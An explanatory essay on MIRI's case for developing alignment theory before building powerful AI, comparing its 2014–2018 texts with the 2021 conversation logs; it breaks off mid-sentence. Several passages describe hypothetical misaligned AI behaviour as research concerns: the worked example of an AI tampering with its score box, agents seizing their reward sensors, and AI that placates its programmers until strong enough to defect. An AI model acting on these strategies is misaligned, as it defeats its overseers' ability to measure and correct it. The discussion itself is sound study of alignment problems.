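# The 2021 MIRI conversations and the case for doing alignment theory first

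## The earlier texts, the 2021 conversations and how to compare them

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California. It works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems more capable than people to do what their makers intend. In a talk at Google (reproduced in MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, described the job very roughly as making sure that people know how to point advanced AI in useful directions by the time they have it.

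Through the 2010s, MIRI's researchers held that the theory of AI smarter than people had to be worked out before anyone built it, whereas engineers in many fields build first and work out the theory afterwards. They put much of their effort into mathematics about idealised reasoners, which they came to call agent foundations. In the autumn of 2021, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, debated alignment in long chat sessions with researchers from other groups, several of whom doubted large parts of this view. MIRI then published the logs. By then both men were much gloomier than MIRI had been in its older publications, but it is harder to tell whether their argument had also changed.

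### The foundations-first case

The foundations-first case is the argument that researchers should answer basic theoretical questions about reasoning and goals before anyone builds powerful AI, because testing and patching will not be enough. No MIRI text sets it out as a numbered argument. Pieced together mainly from *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein (2014), and from the blog post *MIRI's Approach* (2015), it goes roughly like this:

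1. AI systems will one day reason better than people do across the board, and almost any goal gives such a system an incentive to gather resources and to resist correction.
2. Good behaviour in tests does not show that such a system will behave well in use, because it can find plans that neither the tests nor the designers anticipated.
3. Confidence in the system therefore requires an understanding of why it should work. The concepts for that understanding are missing: researchers could not write the program for a well-behaved general AI even with unlimited computing power.
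4. Ordinary AI research may produce powerful systems before it produces those concepts, since methods that nobody understands well can still work well enough.
5. Researchers can make progress on the missing concepts now, and they cannot safely leave the job to the very AI systems whose trustworthiness is in doubt.

Soares and Fallenstein concluded that where mistakes can cost lives, "it is crucial that the theory come first."

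This position is more modest than the slogan suggests. *MIRI's Approach* calls extensive testing essential but not sufficient. Soares and Fallenstein also allowed that people need not solve everything in advance, because early smarter-than-human systems could do some of the design work if people could trust the research those systems produced. The hard part is deciding what must be in place before that trust is reasonable.

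A critic can also reject the argument at any of several steps. Two such objections came up in 2021. A critic can accept that advanced AI is dangerous but expect a long run of weaker systems whose failures will teach researchers most of what they need, or grant that the theory is missing but expect AI to supply it.

### The texts from 2014 to 2018

Seven texts carry most of the case.

- December 2014: the technical agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, which MIRI released on the 23rd with the post *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). It covers six topics: how an agent should model a world that contains it, how it should make decisions, how it should handle mathematical claims that it has not had time to prove, how it can reason about agents smarter than itself, how it can tolerate its designers' errors, and how it can learn what people value.
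- July 2015: *MIRI's Approach*, which explains how MIRI picked its problems. Researchers were to ask what they would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler, for example if they had a computer the size of Jupiter and wanted only to make as much diamond as possible.
- May 2016: a talk at Stanford on the 5th by Yudkowsky (2016), *The AI Alignment Problem*. In the abridged transcript, MIRI's *AI Alignment*, he tries to write down a safe goal for a robot that fills a cauldron, and one attempt after another goes wrong.
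- July 2016: *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor (2016) and three co-authors, among them Yudkowsky. It proposes eight research areas for the case in which advanced AI descends fairly directly from existing machine learning.
- Autumn 2018: "The Rocket Alignment Problem", a dialogue by Yudkowsky about a world where people try to land on the Moon before they understand Newtonian mechanics or calculus.
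- Autumn 2018: "Embedded Agency", by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, which MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) lists among that season's publications. Its subject is reasoners that are part of the world they reason about. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) gives one of its problems as modelling a large physical environment with no sharp line between agent and surroundings.
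- November 2018: the research update by Soares (2018), *2018 Update*, which introduced MIRI's word "deconfusion". By this Soares meant making it possible to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. He also announced new research directions that involved writing software.

MIRI's position was already changing during these four years. MIRI (2016) announced the machine-learning programme in *A new MIRI research program with a machine learning focus* and assigned half of the research team to it. In its older agenda, MIRI had taken no view on when advanced AI would arrive or whether it would resemble existing machine learning. In the new programme, researchers studied what would follow if advanced AI did resemble existing machine learning.

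MIRI's *New paper* (2016) explained how the agent-foundations agenda differed from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper led by Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google Brain. MIRI's agenda started with the least understood long-term problems, because MIRI thought these would need the most work and might change how everyone understood the overall problem. The Google paper began with the long-term problems that applied most directly to existing systems.

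The same post retitled the 2014 agenda *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. In the retitled version, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that "certain theoretical insights" must come first, where they had previously written that the theory must. Anyone who compares the 2021 conversations only with the original will credit them with some softening that had happened years before.

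### Gradient descent, GPT-3 and MuZero

The participants in 2021 took a fair amount of machine learning for granted. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. Gradient descent is the usual way to set them. The engineers choose a loss, which is a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are on some training data. A computer then works out, for every parameter, which direction of change would lower the loss, moves all of them a small step that way, and repeats:

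$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for its slope with respect to each parameter, and $\eta$ for the step size.

A toy model with one parameter shows the mechanism. It predicts $y = \theta x$, the single training example is $x = 2$, $y = 6$, and $\theta$ starts at 1. The model predicts 2, so the squared error is 16 and the slope is $2(2 - 6) \cdot 2 = -16$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the first step moves $\theta$ to 2.6 and the second moves it to 2.92, close to the correct value of 3.

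A large network goes through the same procedure with billions of parameters, and nobody decides what any one of them should mean. The engineers pick the data, the loss and the general layout, and they get a network that scores well but no explanation of how. People who argue for doing foundations first worry about methods like this, which work before anyone can say why.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is a language model, meaning a network trained by gradient descent to predict the next fragment of a text. It writes by repeatedly predicting a fragment and adding it to the text. Its designers gave it no goal in the outside world and no procedure for comparing plans.

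MuZero, from DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), plays board games and Atari video games. Gradient descent shaped its networks too, but its designers added an explicit search. Before each move, the program uses its learned model of the game to try out many possible sequences of moves, scores where they lead, and picks a move based on those scores.

The contrast matters because of what Yudkowsky called consequentialism. He used the word to mean searching over possible courses of action and picking those whose outcomes score high, not the ethical theory. MuZero does this explicitly, within a game. One of the main disagreements of 2021 was whether a system like GPT-3 could become very capable without doing something similar internally.

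### The conversations

Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* describes how alignment had grown from a fringe interest into a medium-sized, respectable field by 2021, with safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, plenty of donors, and reports of slow but encouraging progress. The review also describes Yudkowsky telling everyone in the field that their clever solutions would fail. The conversations were an attempt to argue through that disagreement in writing.

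The conversations took place mostly on Discord, a chat service, between September and November 2021, and MIRI published them between November 2021 and March 2022. *2021 MIRI Conversations* lists Bensinger as the person who edited and posted the series. According to the introduction to the first log, *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty*, the editors corrected typos and a handful of confusing sentences, added paragraph breaks, figures and links, and moved some messages so that replies followed questions. They removed nothing of substance except the names of people who did not want to appear. The logs also contain running summaries that Soares, the moderator, and Richard Ngo wrote in a shared document.

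MIRI's index page gives the dates and subjects:

| 2021 | Log | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 5–12 Sept | Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty | Why an AI strong enough to prevent catastrophe is hard to align |
| 14 Sept | Ngo and Yudkowsky on AI capability gains | Whether "consequentialism" helps to predict what AI will do |
| 14–15 Sept | Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds" | Gradual or sudden progress |
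| 18–20 Sept | Soares, Tallinn, and Yudkowsky discuss AGI cognition | AI that behaves well until it can afford not to |
| 20–21 Sept | Christiano, Cotra, and Yudkowsky on AI progress | Forecasting; computing power against new ideas |
| 21–22 Sept | Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress | Trend lines and economic effects |
| 22–24 Sept | More Christiano, Cotra, and Yudkowsky on AI progress | Whether early prototypes have small effects |
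| 23 Sept–2 Oct | Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism | General rules for forecasting technology |
| 25 Sept | Ngo's view on alignment difficulty | Ngo's own case for more optimism |
| 4 Oct | Ngo and Yudkowsky on scientific reasoning and pivotal acts | How deep an AI's thinking must go to be useful |
| 19 Oct–27 Nov | Christiano and Yudkowsky on AI predictions and human intelligence | Near-term predictions; human evolution |
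| 6–14 Nov | Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures | Why good behaviour may carry over to new situations less well than skill does |

MIRI's index also includes two written pieces on forecasting. One is a fictional dialogue in which Yudkowsky attacks Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" method, and the other is a reply by Holden Karnofsky. Much of this material concerns when powerful AI will arrive and how abruptly, so it is only marginally relevant to the foundations-first case. The exchanges with Ngo and Shah are the most relevant.

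Ngo, then at OpenAI, opened by agreeing that aligning arbitrarily capable AI looks very difficult. He hoped humanity might never face the problem in that form, because AI systems would eventually do most of the work. He thought people might build systems that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less inclined to act on it, such as a superhuman theorem prover with no aims outside mathematics. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo underestimated how much the skills involved have in common. He also insisted on asking what the AI would be for. He thought somebody had to use the first powerful AI for a pivotal act, an action that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world, and he saw no safe and shallow way to do that.

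Ngo's position is the harder of the two to pin down. Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, a set of notes by an outside reader, complains that he often asked questions without stating his own opinion. The same reader credits Soares with identifying their real disagreement: whether AI with "non-scary" thinking could end the period of danger, and whether people would first have a fairly long time to study such AI.

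Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, argued that change would be gradual. In MIRI's summary, he held that the basic technology for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) already existed in systems like GPT-3, and that steadily adding computing power over the coming decades would increase its effects predictably. This is MIRI's paraphrase of an opponent, and Christiano might have qualified it more. Yudkowsky held that nobody yet knew how to build AGI and that its arrival would probably be a surprise, followed very quickly by abilities that could save or destroy the world. If Christiano is right, researchers get many chances to learn from systems that are not yet dangerous, and developing theory in advance is much less urgent.

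Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who was less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, joined the discussion last. He had drafted a summary of the earlier discussion for his *Alignment Newsletter* and sent it round for checking. Carl Shulman, Jaan Tallinn, Beth Barnes and Rob Bensinger also took part in the series.

Two documents from September 2021 accompany the logs. The first is a chat about possible interventions on AGI, in which Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim", saw almost no progress on alignment, and had no research idea of his own that looked likely to change this. Three years earlier, Soares had written that it was "very possible" to clear up enough of the confusion in time. The second document contains Soares's comments, dated 2 to 13 September, on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. MIRI recommends these comments as a good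 account of its leaders' views on timing and on the probability of catastrophe.

### How much weight the logs can bear

On 6 November 2021, after some summaries of the first log had gone wrong, Yudkowsky put a request at the top of it. He asked people not to write that his main idea or key point was such-and-such, but said they could write that he had replied such-and-such. He explained that what he says to people changes drastically with what they find hard to accept, which differs from person to person. The same day, Yudkowsky objected to Shah's draft, which had presented "his main argument". In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), he describes his earlier replies as "customized for Richard Ngo's questions" and adds that he would have emphasized different things in response to other questions.

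If an old claim is missing from the logs, that is usually weak evidence that anyone had dropped it, but the evidence is stronger if the conversation gave someone a reason to state the claim. Suppose Yudkowsky would always have left a claim out if he had given it up, and would have left it out nine times in ten if he still believed it, because nobody asked. Its absence then multiplies the odds that he had given it up by 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Now suppose Ngo had asked a question to which the claim was the obvious answer, so that Yudkowsky would have left it out only one time in five if he still believed it. The factor is then 1/0.2, or 5.

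Yudkowsky gave an example of the uninformative kind. He wrote that in the old days people got stuck on the ideas that a very intelligent system can have almost any goal, that most goals lead to similar intermediate steps such as gaining resources, and that superintelligence is possible at all. By 2021 most people around Open Philanthropy, a large funder of alignment research, were stuck on other points, so he had less reason to argue for these ideas in front of them.

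The older texts were also written for particular audiences. *MIRI's Approach* was part of a summer fundraiser, and Soares used the 2018 update to recruit engineers. The authors differ too. Soares and Yudkowsky wrote or co-wrote several of the earlier texts and took part in the logs, but Fallenstein, Taylor, Garrabrant and Demski are not among the participants listed in the first log. So a sentence from 2014 that Yudkowsky never repeated may be one he would never have written. The sides changed over time as well. In 2016, MIRI thanked Christiano for seeding many of the initial ideas behind its machine-learning programme.

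The published record is also incomplete, because MIRI decided in 2018 to keep new research results private by default. Soares warned that technical details of the new directions would not appear soon. If MIRI's work between 2018 and 2021 changed anyone's mind about theory, the reasons may never have been published.

### Four possible verdicts

Comparing an old claim with the 2021 material can lead to one of four verdicts. For example, an engineer might once have written, "Inspect the bridge every year, because the bolts rust."

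| Verdict | When it applies | What the engineer writes seven years later |
|---|---|---|
| Same claim | The conclusion and the reason both return, in whatever words | "Bolts corrode, so check the bridge annually." |
| Same conclusion with a new reason | The conclusion returns on different grounds | "Check the bridge annually, because traffic has doubled." |
| Changed claim | The conclusion itself is stronger, weaker or different | "Check the bridge every five years." |
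| Left unsaid | Neither the claim nor a rejection of it appears | "The bridge needs a coat of paint." |

The engineer who writes about paint may still believe in annual inspections, so "left unsaid" does not mean "abandoned".

Matching phrases is a poor way to choose between the verdicts. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he was deliberately avoiding his usual terms for search problems because they had confused people, so a claim can return in 2021 without any of its old vocabulary. A small edit can also change a claim. Soares and Fallenstein replaced "the theory" with "certain theoretical insights" and kept nearly everything around it, but the verdict is still a changed claim, because the new sentence allows for building powerful AI with much of the theory unfinished.

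## Why theory was supposed to come first

According to the revised agenda, certain theoretical insights must come first. To work out which ones, MIRI's researchers asked what they would still be unable to do with unlimited computing power. They took the answer to show which parts of the problem nobody yet understood.

### Problems that a faster computer would not solve

Soares argued for the test in *MIRI's Approach* with a story about chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a machine that supposedly played the game. He rightly concluded that a person was hiding inside, but he also argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, while a chess player always has a choice of moves. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly. It would lay out the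 tree of all possible moves and replies, then work backwards from the finished games to find the best move. No real computer can finish that calculation, so practical programs such as Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in the 1990s, search part of the tree and estimate the rest. A programmer who did not know about trees or backtracking would not know what to estimate.

By this standard, Soares thought, researchers in 2015 already understood image recognition in principle. Imagine an indestructible box that displays a picture, asks questions about it and scores the answers. With unlimited computing power, an AI could treat every possible computer program up to some length as a hypothesis about how the box works. It would discard the programs that contradict what it has seen so far, give shorter programs more weight, and choose the plan with the highest expected score:

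$$V(a) = \sum_{p} w_p \, S_p(a), \qquad w_p \propto 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum runs over the programs $p$ that fit the observations, $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits, the weights $w_p$ add up to 1, and $S_p(a)$ is the score that $p$ predicts for plan $a$. This is a bounded version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent.

A small example shows why the box has to be indestructible. Suppose two programs fit the observations, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so the shorter program gets 0.8 and the longer one 0.2. Both predict a score of 10 for answering honestly. For breaking open the box and rewriting its score counter, the shorter program predicts 0 and the longer one predicts 1,000. The expected score is 10 for honest answers and $0.2 \times 1000 = 200$ for tampering, so the AI tampers, even though it estimates that the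 attempt will probably fail.

The diamond problem is harder because there is no box and no score. To make as much diamond as possible, an AI has to look inside its predictions of the world and count the carbon atoms bonded to four others. The programs in the formula only output predicted observations, so the AI has nothing to count. Nobody knew how to write an algorithm that builds a world-model with identifiable carbon atoms, or how to keep "carbon atom" referring to the right things once the AI learned that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Soares took this to mean that some basic concepts were missing, and that researchers could look for them without knowing what kind of AI would come first.

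Several readers objected in the comments that unlimited computing power was a misleading place to start. Jacob Cannell argued that it tempts people to think about predictions far into the future, where the possibilities multiply until nobody could define a sensible goal over them. Children manage with a small model of the world, and their values grow along with it. Another commenter thought that the carbon-atom puzzle might come from the assumption of unlimited computing power. A system with limited resources never has one true model of the world. It switches between rough and detailed models as needed, and its designers have to keep those models connected.

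Soares replied that he would happily accept a heavily statistical answer and did not expect exact solutions. He compared Cannell's position to a defence of the expert systems of the 1970s, which ran on many hand-written rules. Their builders could have said that the world was too messy for theory. Then Judea Pearl and others developed probabilistic graphical models, which represent how uncertain facts depend on each other, and made a whole class of those rules obsolete. Cannell answered that graphical models had displaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks finally replaced expert systems almost everywhere.

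Cannell had the stronger argument about the history, but that history concerns what makes AI capable. Soares was worried about systems that work without anyone knowing why, and neural networks overtaking the better-understood method is an example of what he feared.

### Agents that are part of the world

The formula also assumes that the AI is separate from the box. Soares and Fallenstein found this assumption in the main formal models of the time. In Ray Solomonoff's model of prediction, an agent receives one bit at a time from an environment separate from it. Hutter added actions, which the agent sends back to the environment, but he kept the separation. A real AI runs on hardware inside the world it is trying to predict, and several parts of the theory don't work in that case.

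Solomonoff's agent can include every computable environment in its list of hypotheses, and it has room to represent them all in full. An embedded agent should consider only environments that contain it, and nobody could say exactly which those are or what makes one simpler than another. An embedded agent is also smaller than the world it lives in, so it can't represent even that one world in full.

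Hutter's model also has a problem with scoring. The reward depends on what the agent observes, so an agent that can take control of its own sensors gets the most reward by doing so. Soares and Fallenstein thought that punishing the agent for trying would only teach it to placate its programmers until it was strong enough to succeed.

They had a physical example of a blurred boundary. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies and selects designs, to make a circuit that oscillates. One circuit used the tracks on the board as a radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Bird and Layzell would not have learned this could happen if they had tested designs on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant to them. An engineer who wants an AI to use only its own hardware faces the same difficulty, because that hardware includes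 a motherboard that can act as a radio.

Garrabrant and Demski brought these puzzles together in 2018 under the name "embedded agency". The puzzles are real defects in the formal models, but they don't by themselves establish a danger. A neural network, like a person, is part of the world whether or not anyone has a theory of that, and it may cope well enough. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that a flawed way of reasoning about decisions might still be good enough to produce an AI smarter than people. They worried that its designers would have only intuition to rely on when judging whether it would keep behaving well.

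### Rockets and confusion

People outside MIRI often could not see what such abstract questions had to do with AI safety. Yudkowsky wrote "The Rocket Alignment Problem" for them, and MIRI published it in 2018. In the dialogue, a sceptic called Alfonso questions Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute. Their world has aeroplanes and well-aimed cannons but no calculus, and Alfonso believes that the Sun circles the Earth. Beth's institute is trying to work out how to fire a cannonball so that it keeps circling a perfectly round, airless Earth without landing. Alfonso objects that nobody is going to reach the Moon by cannon.

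Beth agrees. She argues that anyone who knew how to land a rocket softly on the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* uses the same cannonball example and describes an engineer who finds the question out of touch because he cannot yet get a rocket off the launch pad. The example shows that the question practitioners need answered can look useless to them.

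In the real world the cannonball takes one line of algebra. A ball moving in a circle of radius $R$ at speed $v$ accelerates towards the centre at $v^2/R$. Near the ground, gravity supplies an acceleration $g$, so the ball stays up if

$$\frac{v^2}{R} = g, \quad \text{or} \quad v = \sqrt{gR} \approx \sqrt{9.8 \times 6{,}370{,}000} \approx 7{,}900 \text{ metres per second.}$$

No space agency launches anything this way, but engineers need the ideas behind the calculation to plot a course to the Moon. Beth hopes that her problem will lead her to those ideas. She admits that it may not, since nobody can tell in advance which questions will matter.

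Soares called this sort of progress deconfusion, and his example was infinity. Before mathematicians had worked out the concept, even the best thinkers would talk nonsense if asked what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation. Once someone has removed the confusion, an ordinary student can avoid it. Deconfusion therefore need not produce a design for anything, and its value is hard to demonstrate beforehand.

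The dialogue was less successful as an argument. One reader sided with the engineers, arguing that they could launch a rocket, miss the Moon, and fit a curve relating thrust to where the rocket ended up, since a rough model is often good enough. A defender of the dialogue conceded a lot by replying that it only describes how poorly Yudkowsky thinks people understand alignment, and doesn't argue that he is right. The reader's method works if failed launches do little damage and are informative, but not if the first miss is fatal.

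Alfonso raises much the same point when he proposes keeping the Moon in view and steering toward it. Beth says his steering fins may stop working at high altitude, but she puts off answering when he asks why. The case for theory depends heavily on that answer, because people can do without much of the theory if they can keep correcting an AI as it becomes more capable.

### How strong the claim was

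Some of MIRI's writing makes theory sound indispensable. Soares and Fallenstein believed there were "theoretical prerequisites" for designing aligned AI, beyond what is needed to design unaligned AI. They thought a system built from poorly understood rules of thumb might become superintelligent, but that probably nobody could align it afterwards. Beth goes further and says that a plan without a rigorous reason to work in principle will definitely fail in practice.

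Elsewhere, MIRI and its researchers claimed only that their work would help. Soares and Fallenstein also wrote that their research would make aligned systems easier to develop. When MIRI (2016) took questions from the public during a fundraiser, it said that its work would leave researchers "better-positioned" to design systems that people can align.

The two kinds of sentence are compatible. Soares and Fallenstein thought that people needed some formal understanding of why an AI would behave well, but they did not say that every topic on their list was necessary. They considered the topics useful and chose them partly because few others were working on them. They left out program verification, which they called "absolutely crucial", because plenty of researchers were already working on it. They ended by calling for serious work on alignment whether or not it followed their plan.

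A perfectly reliable AI with the wrong goal is still dangerous, so the agenda also covers learning what people value and tolerating designers' mistakes. Beth says that no theorem can make a real rocket certain to arrive. Even her best plans, which seem certain to work under good conditions, have a success rate of around 85 percent.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted both a precise account of the problem an AI is meant to solve and an account of why a particular practical system should be expected to solve it. They thought the second had to wait until such systems existed, and they proposed to work on the first.

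### Taylor, Dewey and Soares in 2017

By 2017 people usually called the mathematical core of this programme "highly reliable agent design". *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) describes it as one of the most ambitious and controversial approaches to AI safety. Even sympathetic outsiders struggled to get a clear argument for it from MIRI.

MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced an attempt by Jessica Taylor to write the motives down. She distinguished reasoning that an AI's designers understand, because they programmed it, from reasoning that arises inside a component they trained. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, people designed the search through possible moves, but nobody wrote whatever goes on inside the network that suggests them. Her argument was roughly as follows:

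1. The first AI systems capable of a pivotal act will be good at reasoning about consequences.
2. If AI research continues as usual, nobody will know how to build such reasoning into the part that designers understand.
3. It will therefore arise inside trained components.
4. Reasoning that arises there is likely to come with more or less random goals.
5. The first such systems will therefore pursue goals that conflict with human interests, with catastrophic results.

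Taylor saw several ways to avoid this problem. People could do the long-range planning themselves and use limited AI as a tool. The designed part of the system might stay in control after all. Researchers might learn to align a system whose reasoning had arisen in training, which was Christiano's project. Or they might discover a simple core of good reasoning and make sure people built AI from it, which was the purpose of agent foundations. Taylor acknowledged that nobody had cleanly argued that decision theory and MIRI's other topics were the right way to find that core, and that the choice rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to spell out.

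In the discussion below her post, Soares said he expected people to build highly capable AI without first understanding good reasoning, and then to find it much harder to align. He was correcting the idea that he thought this understanding was necessary to build it. If it were, he would have been less worried, because anyone able to build such AI would already have the understanding.

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his doubts about MIRI's programme the same year. He agreed with more of MIRI's case than most critics did. He accepted that AIXI and the other formal models were unsatisfying, that some mistakes in an AI's design could be catastrophic, and that people should worry if they could not describe an advanced system in a way that made them confident in it. His colleagues had spent over a hundred hours trying to write a more detailed argument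 for the programme, but settled for a simple one, that people who do not know what they are doing will make mistakes, and with advanced AI even small mistakes can be disastrous.

He doubted that agent foundations would provide the missing description. He knew of no one who had used a complete set of axioms for an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real one. AIXI was the obvious candidate, but as far as he could tell it had not been applicable. Exact theories might also take too much computation to approximate, or might use concepts that fit real systems badly. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review MIRI papers. Their reaction, and that of Open Philanthropy's own technical advisers, suggested that the research had little potential to reduce risk.

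Dewey estimated about a 20 percent chance that a mature version of the programme would significantly help people build aligned AI if little other alignment research took place. He lowered this to about 10 percent when he took the alternatives into account. He favoured training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He also expected that if a lack of theory did cause trouble, some of it would show up in earlier and less dangerous systems. He still wanted Open Philanthropy to support some of the work, because few others would and MIRI's researchers might be right.

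Soares called Dewey's simple version of the argument a decent summary, but he amended it. He did not expect AI code to be free of bugs, and he thought a serious flaw would usually just stop the system from working. He worried about early choices that look small but are hard to undo. In the 1970s, for example, the designers of the C programming language marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programmers were still dealing with the resulting security holes decades later.

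Soares also explained why MIRI's topics did not correspond to particular disasters. One topic was logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things you already know, such as the result of an unfinished calculation. Any AI that reasons about the physical world will have this kind of uncertainty, and he thought that designers who understood such reasoning could deal better with many different failures. MIRI studied it for that reason, not because someone had pictured an AI failing for lack of the theory.

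The two men may have meant different things by "theory". Dewey was asking for a complete description that engineers could apply to a real system. Soares pointed to probability theory, which helps people design and criticise learning algorithms even though no practical algorithm follows its rules perfectly, and he wondered whether he and Dewey had misunderstood each other. Soares's version is easier to believe, but it makes the research harder to assess, because any result might later turn out to have clarified something. Dewey's point about the lack of precedents is a strong objection to treating theory as a blueprint for AI, but a much weaker one to treating it as a source of concepts.

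### Yudkowsky's assessment in 2021

In the September 2021 chat about AGI interventions, an anonymous participant asked Yudkowsky how he would reassign alignment researchers if he were their dictator. He said his first reaction was "I don't know," and he did not assign anyone to MIRI's list of open problems. That omission is informative because the list would have been the obvious answer in 2015, when Soares said his approach generated more questions than MIRI could study.

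He said almost everybody in the field was "bouncing off the real hard problems at the center". He blamed this partly on incentives: people prefer projects they know will succeed and produce a publishable paper, and real research offers no such assurance.

His exceptions show what he valued. He said that Christiano was trying to have foundational ideas, that all of them were wrong, and that something might go right if there were ten more of him. He thought Chris Olah, who studied what goes on inside neural networks, would achieve far too little too late but was on a path to something important. He also credited Stuart Armstrong with good work on formalising the problem of getting an AI to accept being switched off, and various people at MIRI with useful notions "here and there", such as Taylor's quantilization. A quantilizer takes a range of actions that people trust, such as those a person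 might take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from, say, the top tenth instead of taking the best. Any harmful action is then at most ten times as likely as it was in the trusted range, whereas an AI that always takes the best-scoring action might choose it every time.

This is faint praise for MIRI's own research. The credit to Christiano is surprising because Taylor had classified his project as an alternative to agent foundations. By 2021, Yudkowsky evidently thought a "foundational" idea could come from someone trying to align trained systems directly.

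Another participant told Yudkowsky that he underrated small problems, since people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky denied this. He suspected that they put the same value on decades of small steps but disagreed about how many decades were left and how hard the whole problem was. He expected people to end up with a model that would kill everyone if they made it more powerful, and to have no way to read its thoughts or train it safely.

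Soares had described something similar in his 2017 reply to Dewey. He thought one of the two most likely ways for a careful team to fail was that it could easily see that its system was misaligned but could not work out how to fix it in any reasonable time. He offered this as a reason why catastrophe was not the most likely result of a serious flaw. In 2021 Yudkowsky added that competitors would build the same thing within months or a couple of years, which would make the delay fatal.

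Elsewhere in 2021 he imagined having a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple methods that work. The image makes sense only if he thought that alignment was solvable and that people lacked the knowledge to solve it, which Beth could also have said about rockets.

### What happened to the hope

In a public question session in 2015, Soares said he hoped to have a "fully naturalized AIXI" in five years, meaning a solid theory of how to build a friendly AI by brute force, given absurd amounts of computing power. Such a theory would have solved both the diamond problem and the puzzles about embedded agents, at least in principle, but MIRI did not have one in 2020.

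In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research push it had begun in 2017 had largely failed and would no longer be its main effort. The announcement concerned the newer work from Soares's 2018 update, not agent foundations, and some MIRI researchers carried on with the older mathematics. Still, it helps explain why Yudkowsky had no research direction to recommend nine months later. Both he and Soares felt that their past attempts at alignment research had failed, and neither knew of a new direction promising enough to focus on. In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

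Expectations about when AGI would arrive had changed most. Soares and Fallenstein had recommended their topics whether smarter-than-human AI was ten years away or a hundred. In his comments on Carlsmith's report, Soares put the chance of AGI by 2070 at around 85 percent and said he would not be shocked to learn that some group was already on the brink. Theory that takes decades is worth pursuing on the first view but probably too late on the second, even if it would be just as useful to whoever has it.

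The kind of understanding that seemed most urgent had changed too. Soares and Fallenstein had postponed explaining why a particular system should behave well, but now there were actual systems to explain. When Yudkowsky complained that nobody could tell whether a trained network was plotting against people, he was asking for that explanation. A theory of ideal agents might help researchers know what to look for in such a network, but they would still need a way to find it.

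The verdict on the need for understanding is therefore *same claim*. Yudkowsky still thought that testing and patching would fail and that people needed insights they did not have, though he was less particular about where the insights should come from. The verdict on the prospect of supplying them in time is *changed claim*, because what was "very possible" in 2018 had become something he called a miracle. MIRI's summary of the chat lists what he recommended instead, including closed machine-learning experiments and a search for exceptional researchers with new ideas.

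No one in that chat said that MIRI's chosen topics, such as decision theory, logical uncertainty and embedded agency, were especially important. Yudkowsky did not argue that they had been the wrong things to study. But he was directly invited to recommend them and did not, which suggests that he had at least stopped regarding them as the best use of the time left.

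## What mathematical proof was meant to provide

People who came across MIRI's mathematics often assumed that its purpose was to prove an AI safe before anyone switched it on. MIRI tried to correct them in a blog post, *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. ("Friendly" was Yudkowsky's older word for an AI that is good for people.)

The post's main comparison is with cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break his cipher could also factor a certain large number, a task believed to take impossibly long. People called the cipher provably secure, but nobody had proved that factoring is hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break it much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message the attacker chose. Security proofs also tend to leave out the physical computer, whose power consumption can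 reveal secrets. Some proofs are wrong. In 2009 researchers easily broke a "provably secure" signature scheme because its four-page proof contained a mistake.

MIRI expected the same trouble with AI, since a formal definition of Friendliness could miss something people care about. It still thought proof was indispensable, because an AI with a proof of correctness "might work" and one without "definitely won't work". MIRI did not expect anyone to verify a whole AI, and suggested that proofs might cover only its top layer of control.

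### Where the belief came from

In October 2014 MIRI added a note to the post with passages by Yudkowsky that could have caused the confusion. In 2008 he had written that the only way he could see to make a Friendly AI was to build a mind whose changes to itself were "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic". He had explained in 2005 that proof was attractive because, if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten.

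Suppose an AI rewrites itself 10,000 times, and each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of damaging its goals. The goals survive with probability

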